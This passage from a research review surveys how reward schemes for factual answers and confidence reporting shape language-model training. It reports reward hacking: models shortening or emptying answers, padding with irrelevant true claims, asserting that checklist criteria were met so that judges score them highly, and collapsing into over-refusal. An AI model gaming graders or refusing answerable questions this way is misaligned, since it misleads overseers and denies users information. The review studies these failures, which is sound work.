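Other researchers have let the vote change during training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model's latest answers determine the reference at each step. Gupta and Joshi describe several long runs of this type that collapsed. In one, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% while the model's own reward kept rising. Yue and Vance fixed the votes before training, so the model could not raise its reward by shifting the majority towards an easier answer. But a fixed vote can't correct an error the model makes consistently from the start.

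### How far the findings extend

The strongest results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and answers of a few words. Three smaller models showed the same effect more weakly. Both lost categories came from PopQA, and Yue and Vance wrote the list of capitals after noticing that judges rejected such answers. With the more lenient judges, the evidence for a loss comes mainly from Llama, whose runs with the same judge refused between 10% and 68% of the former-state capitals.

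Nearly all runs used the same 0.5-point reward for abstaining and an unusually strong KL anchor, with a β of 0.2 compared with 0.001 in TruthRL. The anchor probably helped the models keep the knowledge they were refusing to use. Without it, two Llama runs with a lenient judge answered 39% of TriviaQA questions correctly when forced to answer, down from 75% before training.

It is also unclear whether a judge can cause the same loss in longer conversations. Yue and Vance prepared a test with 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests, in which a model could help or refuse. The two judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in particular categories. There was therefore no blind spot for a model to learn, so Yue and Vance did not train any models on the task.

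## Long answers: brevity, vagueness and partial credit

A model writing a biography or summarising a report can play safe without saying "I don't know". It can leave out anything it is unsure of, or make claims too vague to refute. Graders of long answers often have no category for abstention, but many still reward omission and vagueness because they count false claims and ignore missing facts.

### Why one true claim beats 45 out of 50

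These graders typically use a language model to split an answer into separate factual claims and check each one against search results or a supplied document. The usual score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. An answer with one claim, which is true, has a precision of 100%, while an answer with 45 true claims out of 50 has a precision of 90%, even though it gives the reader 45 times as many facts.

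Precision has a break-even threshold too. Suppose an answer contains T claims, of which F are supported, and the model could add another that has probability q of being supported. The expected precision becomes (F + q)/(T + 1), which is higher than before only if

q > F/T.

The threshold for adding a claim is therefore the answer's current precision. If that precision is 90%, adding a claim that is 85% likely to be true lowers the expected score. A model that maximises precision should state only the claim it is most sure of.

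Some rewards are stricter and give 1 point only if every claim is supported. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims earns the point 60% of the time and one with 50 claims earns it 8% of the time.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, show how misleading precision can be. They retrained one model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. The method with the highest precision on biographies, FAITH, scored 37%, compared with 35% for the original model, but it produced an average of 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6. On a second set of prompts, most of FAITH's answers contained no claims, and its precision was 10% if those answers counted as 0 and 78% if they were left out. FAITH's answers are probably short because its training examples were very short, not because the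 model learned to avoid errors by saying less.

### When precision was the only reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a version of GRPO to write long factual answers. Their reward is

F/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × W.

The first term measures precision and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer over the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. Including W should keep answers relevant and helpful. The constants a and b set the weights.

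The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged the final comparisons with the untrained model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
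| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not lead to very short answers. The number of supported claims rose, and the total number of claims fell only from about 46 to 40. The formula may explain this. Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also means that a single true claim earns 0.5, while 45 out of 50 earns 0.88. (Eight flawless claims earn 0.89, so a fairly short perfect answer still beats a long good one.)

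Relevance suffered instead. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The detail term made this worse, because true statements about a related subject raised both detail and precision. Adding the relevance term restored the judge's preference and lowered precision by less than 2 points. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so its reward has no separate term for detail.

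Training on selected examples did make answers shorter. The model was trained on the most precise of ten generated answers to each question, which raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers used only pairs of similar length, because the more precise answer tends to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to write less.

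Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gains, but they trained for only a tenth as long. Precision on biographies rose by about 1 point, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They also found that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, so padding can raise it. Such claims appeared in 36% of their retrained model's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that produce long answers, so the shorter training didn't teach the model to pad more than the others.

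### When answers shrank

Answers became much shorter in the experiments reported in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). (This is not the team that compared models' decisions with their stated confidence.) The reward was 1 point if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 points for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for giving too little information.

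The second deduction is too small to encourage much detail. A bare answer that is certain to be right earns 0.8 points, while a detailed one earns, on average, its chance of being entirely right. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, a detailed answer averages 0.81 points with four claims and 0.77 with five, so the model scores higher with the bare answer once the detailed one would need five or more claims.

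The table shows how training affected Qwen3-4B. FACTS Grounding contains questions about a supplied document, LongFact contains requests for detailed explanations, and FActScore contains requests for biographies.

| Question set | Answers with every claim supported | Share of claims supported | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 47% → 79% | 84% → 93% | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| LongFact | 38% → 73% | 90% → 97% | 22.6 → 14.7 |
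| FActScore | 5% → 44% | 29% → 76% | 16.6 → 8.0 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the number of supported claims. On LongFact, the average answer lost about 6 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones. Cutting them was worthwhile only if a false claim does at least three times as much harm as a true one does good. The ratio on FACTS Grounding is nearly the same. On FActScore, the shorter biographies had more supported claims per answer (6.1, up from 4.8) and fewer unsupported ones (1.9, down from 11.8).

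Refusals may account for most of the 44% for FActScore. An answer with no claims counts as fully supported, and Wang and colleagues found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biographies.

Wang and colleagues call the tendency towards "overly brief or uninformative answers" reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the developer intended. They tested two countermeasures. The first gave a bonus when a judge rated the answer more informative than the untrained model's, regardless of accuracy. This hardly increased the number of claims. They suspect the judge still rated the shorter answers higher because the untrained model's long ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. This made answers longer, but on all three sets of questions they were less accurate than those from any other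 method compared. Trivial and false claims counted as much as important true ones, so the model could raise its score without giving the information the question called for.

### Paying for what the answer should contain

In a follow-up, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, reward models for covering specific content. Two language models each write a checklist for every question, and a third merges them into one list of at most 25 points, marked as required or optional. A judge then decides which points the answer covers. With C for the coverage score, the rule is

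C = 0.8 × (required points covered / all required points),

until the answer covers every required point. After that, optional points can add up to 0.2.

They compared five rewards. G is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, and W is again 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. The best compromise was

0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × W.

If only G counts, a brief answer that is entirely true but covers nothing on the checklist earns 1, and a complete answer with one false claim earns 0. With the combined reward, the brief answer earns 0.5. The complete answer also earns 0.5 if the judge prefers it, so one doubtful claim no longer cancels the credit for the rest of the answer.

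The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The first three columns are averages over FACTS Grounding, LongFact and two versions of FActScore, one with reference documents and one without. CL-bench tests how well a model uses unfamiliar information in a supplied text. The last column shows how often the model's creative writing beat a fixed baseline's.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
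|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and preference | 31% | 42% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Support and checklist | 26% | 48% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Support, checklist and preference | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Checklist only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |

The drop in coverage from 46% to 33% overstates the effect of rewarding support alone. About 70% of the drop comes from biographies written without documents, where coverage fell from 39% to about 4%. But coverage on those biographies fell to 4% or 5% under every reward, even the one based only on the checklist. The comparison is cleaner on FACTS Grounding, where rewarding support alone halved the number of claims and lowered coverage from 60% to 43%, while the combined reward raised coverage to 75%. The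 combined reward also increased the share of fully supported answers from 44% to 58%, though rewarding support alone increased it to 81%.

The losses in creative writing suggest that the model's caution carried over to tasks where unsupported claims hardly matter. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect when a model trained on factual questions began to answer "I don't know" on a multiple-choice science test.

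A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, cut back more than the first. Under the two rewards without a checklist, its claims fell from 19 per answer to about 9 and its coverage from 36% to roughly 20%. The paper's summary and detailed tables disagree on several DeepSeek figures, so only large differences are reliable. In early runs that rewarded support alone, the model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers. Without this penalty, the model would probably have cut back even more.

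A checklist can also be exploited if the judge believes what a response claims about itself. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of training on such checklists, reports that a model increasingly asserted that its responses met the criteria, even when the requested explanation was missing. The judge could give these responses high scores. The scores fell when a revised prompt told the judge to disregard such assertions and quote supporting text for each criterion.

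### Credit for half an answer

The middle category can also hold partly correct answers. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested how partial credit affects training. They gave Qwen3-1.7B requests with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 points for each constraint the response met. The other gave 1 point for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

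When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could cause it to learn only the easier one, while it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. Either reward tended to work well if the model started out about equally good at both.

In Shang and colleagues' simplified theory, the push towards a response is its current probability times its advantage, here its reward minus the average reward. Suppose 1% of responses meet both constraints, 30% meet one, and the rest meet neither. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.16, and the pushes are

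both constraints: 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.008

one constraint: 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) ≈ 0.102.

The push towards half-correct responses is about twelve times as strong. As half-correct responses become more common, the average reward approaches 0.5 and their advantage disappears, but by then fully correct responses may be too rare to have much influence. With the all-or-nothing reward, the average is 0.01, so half-correct responses have a slightly negative advantage and only fully correct ones are reinforced. Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit can delay learning for arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their proof treats responses as unrelated options. If half-correct and fully correct responses are similar, reinforcing one can also make the other more likely, and the delay may not occur.

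Partial credit helps when full success is too rare to learn from. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain a fully correct one. In the other groups, the all-or-nothing reward is 0 for every response, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Shang and colleagues also found cases where the all-or-nothing reward failed but partial credit quickly taught the model both constraints, even though one was initially much harder.

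This kind of stalling differs from a strategic retreat. A model that has learned to satisfy only one of two constraints earns 0.5 points instead of 1, and it usually risks nothing by attempting the second, because it keeps the credit for the first. A model that abstains would give up a guaranteed score by attempting an answer. Changing the payoffs can remove the reason to retreat, but a stalled model already has a reason to improve and needs more examples of full success.

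The two can also occur together. In the collapse that Che and colleagues studied, the model had an incentive to retreat, and its learning then stalled before it could answer the easy questions.

### Do hedges and lists fool a judge?

Yue and Vance found that a strict grader can train a model to refuse a whole subject. A lenient grader might train it to hedge or list several answers. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 20% and 15% to three possible birthdays. If the grader accepts any reply that contains the right date, the model earns an average of 0.4 points by naming only the most likely date and 0.75 by naming all three.

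Some developers want models to give several candidate answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to do this and notes that, when only one answer is right, its reward is equivalent to pass@K, a measure of whether at least one of K attempts succeeds. Giving several answers is a loophole only when the user expects one.

Grading instructions contain different rules meant to close this loophole. Like SimpleQA's grader, the one in *SealQA* (2025) accepts a hedged right answer but rejects a list of alternatives. *SimpleQA Verified* puts such lists in the middle category, so a list earns no more than "I don't know". If wrong answers lose points, however, a list is still safer than a single guess.

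AI graders seem to favour vague writing more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared specific answers with versions rewritten to make many broad claims, such as that exercise "supports health". They tested four reward models (models trained to score answers) and three language-model judges on 100 questions, most about language technology. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs, and both kinds of grader chose the vague version more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest vague statements may escape penalties because they are harder to prove false. But they didn't train a model against these graders, so they don't show that a model trained this way would learn to be vague.

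There is little direct evidence of such learning. Gao and colleagues reported that their models' answers became ambiguous when one judge assigned all three grades. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge learned to put several possible lines of dialogue in parentheses, among other tricks. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge. In *R1-Searcher* (2025), rewarding any answer that contained the reference text often led to long responses with unnecessary material around the right answer, but this reward used text matching, not a judge.

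In *SanSi* (2026), by contrast, training increased the average answer length from 2.6 words to between 3.6 and 5.5, depending on the reward. With one of these rewards, 17.5% of answers contained the reference answer plus extra words, up from 2%. The extra words were mostly harmless, such as the year after a film title, and the grader classed at most 0.7% of all answers as hedged.

None of these studies isolates the effect of giving credit for hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) offers a way to test the judge by showing it neutral, confident and doubtful versions of the same answer and checking whether the verdict changes. Testing the model would require training two copies on the same questions, giving only one copy credit for hedges and lists, and then counting how often each copy uses them on new questions.

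## Asking for a confidence number instead of a category

A grader can also remove the option to abstain. The model then answers every question and gives a probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer is right. The user, or a program acting for the user, decides whether that probability is high enough. The model can no longer earn a fixed score by saying "I don't know". But the grader must also score the probability, and a badly chosen scoring rule would encourage a different kind of evasion.

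### Why an honest number scores best

Proper scoring rules reward a forecaster most, on average, for reporting the true belief. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome Y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected squared error is

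q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − q)² is smallest when c = q, so reporting confidence honestly is best for every q. Understating or overstating confidence by 0.2 adds the same 0.04 to the expected penalty, so the rule doesn't favour caution.

Other plausible scores lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between c and Y. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives an expected penalty of only 0.3. A model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate.

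### Reporting the average every time

The obvious safe choice is now to give the same middling number for every question. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. If it always reports 0.5, its expected squared error is 0.25 per question. If it reports 0.9 and 0.1 where they apply, the expected error is 0.09 on both kinds of question, which is 0.16 lower.

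The model benefits even if it separates the two groups imperfectly. Reports of 0.7 and 0.3 already lower the error to 0.13. But under a large penalty for wrong answers, a model that can't yet tell easy questions from hard ones may score best by refusing them all.

A developer who looks only at calibration could still miss this retreat. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. A model that always reports 0.5 and is right half the time has a calibration error of 0. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that always reports the same number gets an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

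### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models on a combination of correctness and the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

Y − (c − Y)².

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At a confidence of 0.5, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

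The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation of rewards. The model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong with its answer and then writes a confidence number. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one of the two essential paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third.

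The table compares this version with other ways of training the same model. The three-way reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The researchers told the model trained with this reward not to abstain during the test.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Squared error | Calibration error | Six other question sets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
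| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Three-way reward | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. A model could get part of this gain by reporting its average accuracy for every answer. If it were right 62.1% of the time and always reported 0.621, its expected squared error would be 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. But the RLCR model's reports covered the whole range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, and its answers were correct more often when it reported higher confidence. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards almost always reported between 0.9 and 1.

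The reward improved calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. Without that discussion, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the discussion to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. A separate classifier that predicted whether the model trained for accuracy was right matched RLCR's calibration error and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. But the classifier requires a second large model, and its AUROC advantage disappeared on other subjects.

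A model's confidence numbers can also be inconsistent with each other. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar question sets. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that models give lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration do not remove these inconsistencies. The paper proposes a reward that penalises sets of probabilities a bettor could exploit for a guaranteed profit. Training on this reward produced more consistent probabilities than training on the Brier score.

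### How calibration alone rewards failure

For a given answer, a model gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its confidence honestly, but training can also change the model's answers. As a reward, the score is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An honest model that is correct with probability q earns 1 − q(1 − q) on average, so below 50% accuracy it can raise its reward by becoming less accurate. The average reward is 0.79 at 30% accuracy, 0.91 at 10%, and a perfect 1 for a model that is always wrong and always reports 0.

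Damani and colleagues took a model that had learned to answer HotpotQA questions with 63% accuracy and continued training it on the Brier score alone. Accuracy fell to 0% because the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. This is much the same as refusing every question, even though the model had no option to abstain. When they applied the reward only to the discussion and the confidence number, leaving the answer out of the update, accuracy stayed at 62%.

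A bonus for correct answers removes the incentive. If a right answer earns an extra α points, the honest model's average becomes

1 + (α − 1)q + q².

| Bonus α | Average at 10% accuracy | Average at 30% accuracy | Gain from improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.09 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.39 | +0.28 |

RLCR sets α, the bonus for a right answer, to 1, which is just enough in theory. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* recommends a bonus above 1, because at α = 1 the incentive to be right vanishes, though only when the model reports a confidence of 0. A right answer then earns the bonus of 1 but loses 1 for underconfidence, so it earns no more than a wrong answer. With α = 2, a right answer earns more than a wrong one at every confidence level. RLCR's runs did not get stuck at zero confidence, so the larger bonus is a precaution, more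 likely to matter on questions the model almost never gets right.

The scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every case. With a bonus of 1, a deliberate non-answer reported at confidence 0 earns 0, while an honest answer earns more than 0 on average only if it is at least about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues tested this on a small game in which the model saw a few draws and guessed which of five possible outcomes would come next. With the logarithmic score, the model gave the non-answer nearly every time and was never right. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic score did not cause this problem on HotpotQA, where the model knew more.

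### One number for every threshold

A number also lets users choose their own thresholds. Wu, Liu and colleagues first tried to achieve this with categories in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They drew a random threshold t for each training question, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching error penalty. The trained model largely ignored the threshold, and even declined questions at a threshold of 0, where abstaining can never help. GRPO's normalisation may have erased the penalties, as it did for He and colleagues, but Wu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

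Their solution was to have the model state a confidence c and to let a simple rule abstain whenever c is below t. They derive the reward for c from the three-way scheme itself. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which makes t the break-even threshold. A model that reports c answers at every threshold below c and abstains at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its reward is

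2c − c² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong.

Training on the confidence number with RLCR's reward, Y − (c − Y)², is equivalent to giving the model three-way exams at every possible threshold and averaging the results. Developers who care more about some thresholds can give them more weight in the average, which produces other proper scoring rules.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with this reward and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary training for accuracy and 0.71 for GPT-5. They emphasise that abstention, averaged over all thresholds, raised the ratio of right to wrong answers by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 started from a much better ratio and stayed ahead, with about 2.6 right answers per wrong one, compared with 1.5 for the small model.

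The next table applies a threshold of 0.5 to each model's stated confidence. The scores use an error penalty of 1 and are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy without abstaining | BeyondAIME: score | SimpleQA: accuracy without abstaining | SimpleQA: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | −0.37 | 6.2% | −0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B after confidence training | 39.5% | +0.18 | 5.8% | −0.40 |
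| GPT-5 | 68.0% | +0.40 | 43.8% | +0.17 |

On mathematics, the small model scored worse than it would have by always abstaining before training, and clearly better afterward. On SimpleQA, whose factual questions were unlike anything in its training, its loss halved, but it would still have scored higher by always abstaining. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. The AUROC on SimpleQA did rise from 0.56 to 0.70, but the model's confidence numbers remained far too high.

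They also tested the critic's reward prediction as a confidence estimate. The critic is a second network trained by PPO, the reinforcement learning method they used for most runs. Its predictions were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence numbers on BeyondAIME, with a calibration error of 0.06 against 0.18, but worse on SimpleQA, with 0.67 against 0.46.

For long solutions, the model can give a confidence for each step, so a user sees doubtful steps highlighted instead of losing the whole answer. But the grader checks only the final result, so training has to combine the steps' confidences into one number. If it multiplies them, ten steps at 80% give a total of 11%, which can be suitably low for a wrong solution even though the model is overconfident about every step. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify the weakest step. With this method, the AUROC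 for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right.

### Answer in training, abstain in use

Che and colleagues reach a similar design by analyzing models that collapse into refusing every question. In their method, the model answers every training question and earns a Brier-based reward plus a bonus for correctness. The error penalty is used only after training, when it sets how confident the model must be for its answer to be shown. At a penalty of 4.5, for instance, the system shows an answer if the reported confidence is above 0.82. Changing the penalty doesn't require retraining the model.

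When a model must report a confidence c in an answer that has probability q of being right, the push on the report is 2(q − c). This push grows with the size of the error, whereas the push towards answering fades in the collapse. If the model reports 0.01 for an answer that is 95% likely to be right, the push towards a higher number is close to its maximum.

This guarantee applies to a number that the model computes directly. If the model writes the number as text, it is again choosing among options, and the push can fade once the model is almost certain to write 0. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because language models usually start out overconfident. They also show that a proper score is not enough. When they made the reward constant for all reports below the threshold, reported confidence drifted down to the threshold and the results got worse, even though honest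 reporting still earned the maximum reward.

In the simulation where a model trained to abstain ended up answering nothing, the repaired version answered 44% of the questions, close to the ideal 47%, and earned 97% of the best possible score. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2 on the mixture of easy and hard questions that had caused the collapse. Over three runs, coverage of the easy questions rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, coverage ended at 0.98 and accuracy at 94%.

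These results are less conclusive than they look, because the models never stated a confidence. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations, produced the number after the model had read the question. In the smaller model, the probe was not very informative. Its squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.22, but at 69% accuracy, reporting 0.69 for every question would give an expected error of 0.21, assuming the published error and accuracy cover the same questions. Che and colleagues say that the smaller runs confirm the direction of the change but not near-ideal performance. The larger model's error of 0.05 is slightly better than the 0.06 from a constant report.

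Asking for a confidence number also depends on a reliable grader. With a judge like the strict one in Yue and Vance's experiments, a score that rewards honest confidence would train the model to predict the judge's verdict, so it would report low confidence in the capitals of former states. It would still name them, though, and a developer could correct the confidence numbers afterwards without having to get the model to start giving those answers again.

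### Keeping the categories

Categories can still reward honesty if the payoffs are right. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, study students who review each other's homework. For each point that an instructor might raise, a student's review agrees, disagrees or says nothing. The researchers assume that a silent student knows only how common the point is, and they call a score proper if it meets two conditions:

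- A student who knows the truth does best by reporting it.
- A student who knows only how common the point is does best, on average, by saying nothing.

Suppose that 20% of submissions have a certain flaw. Under an ordinary scheme with 1 for a right verdict, 0.5 for silence and 0 for a wrong verdict, a student who hasn't read the homework can say "no flaw" every time and earn 0.8 on average. One of the proper schemes they describe, the V-shaped rule, gives these scores instead:

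| Review | Flaw present | No flaw | Average for a student who hasn't read the homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a flaw" | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| "There is no flaw" | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Says nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Students now gain nothing by guessing, while reading the homework raises their score to 1 or 0.625. The middle category keeps its fixed value, and the scores for the other verdicts depend on how easy they are to guess. The rule assumes that students either know the answer or don't. A student who thinks a flaw is 30% likely scores best by declaring one, so the report doesn't show how unsure the student was.

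Proper payoffs also don't guarantee that training will find the honest policy, as the collapses under large error penalties showed. Lu and colleagues used their rules to score written reviews, not to train a model, so they didn't test whether training would find it.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained models with categories, but put the category in a separate label instead of in the answer. In their method, FiSCoRe, the model always answers and then adds "sure" or "unsure". It produces ten answers to each question, and a program groups those with the same meaning. The model earns a point for labelling an answer "sure" if its group has at least five answers, or "unsure" if the group is smaller. The correct label can therefore differ between answers to the same question, whereas earlier methods gave the whole question one uncertainty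 score. The model gets a separate reward for correct answers.

After training on one set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B scored 71 out of 100 on TriviaQA, compared with 65 when the same training used a single uncertainty score per question. The measure balances answering what the original model knew against declining what it did not. Qwen2.5-7B scored 81, compared with 72 for the single-score version. On the kind of question used in training, though, both models did better with some simpler methods.

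FiSCoRe needs its correctness reward for the same reason that the Brier score does. A model could earn every available point for confidence by inventing ten different answers and labelling them all "unsure". When An and Xu removed the correctness reward, the model labelled almost everything "unsure". Reliability was higher when correctness counted for more than confidence, which agrees with Che and colleagues' advice on α. Like the vote in Yue and Vance's method, rewarding agreement between answers also rewards a model for being sure of a mistake it makes every time.

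### Does stated confidence follow the truth?

All of these designs need a number or label that is informative about correctness. But Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

Kumaran tested eight models, four of which reason before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing that a second stage would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. The probability that a model assigned to its chosen option showed no such gap.

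The gap alone doesn't prove the point. If a model withheld every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence would perfectly predict its decisions even if it was a genuine but imperfect estimate of whether its answers were correct. So Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. In the four models that don't reason before answering, the remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. The option probabilities are a poor measure of uncertainty in reasoning models, so for those models the evidence is mainly the gap itself.

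Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. Just after the model answered, and before it saw the second prompt, a probe of its activations predicted its later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran then shifted the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence. Shifting them towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, so this internal state influences the decision.

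But models don't always act on their stated confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models placed bets that contradicted their stated confidence and often failed to use a search tool when their confidence was low. Wang and colleagues found that models ignored both the stated penalty and their own confidence when deciding whether to abstain. Perhaps stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer, but is a poor guide to how it will bet or when it will search.

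The training methods can answer part of the objection. Kumaran studied models as their developers released them, and suggests that ordinary training may reward a confident or cautious manner without tying it to whether the answer is right. RLCR and Wu and colleagues' method reward the confidence number according to whether the answer is right, and with both methods the number became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model also no longer decides when to abstain, since a fixed rule applies the threshold. If the number still partly reflects the model's readiness to commit, the rule will be less accurate, but the model can't gain any reward by declining.

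Neither team checked how much of that readiness remains after training. Che and colleagues cite Kumaran's finding as a limit on their own results, because their probe did not use stated confidence. Running Kumaran's two-stage test on a model before and after RLCR would show whether the gap closes. The test would be most useful on subjects outside the training data, where the numbers are least reliable.
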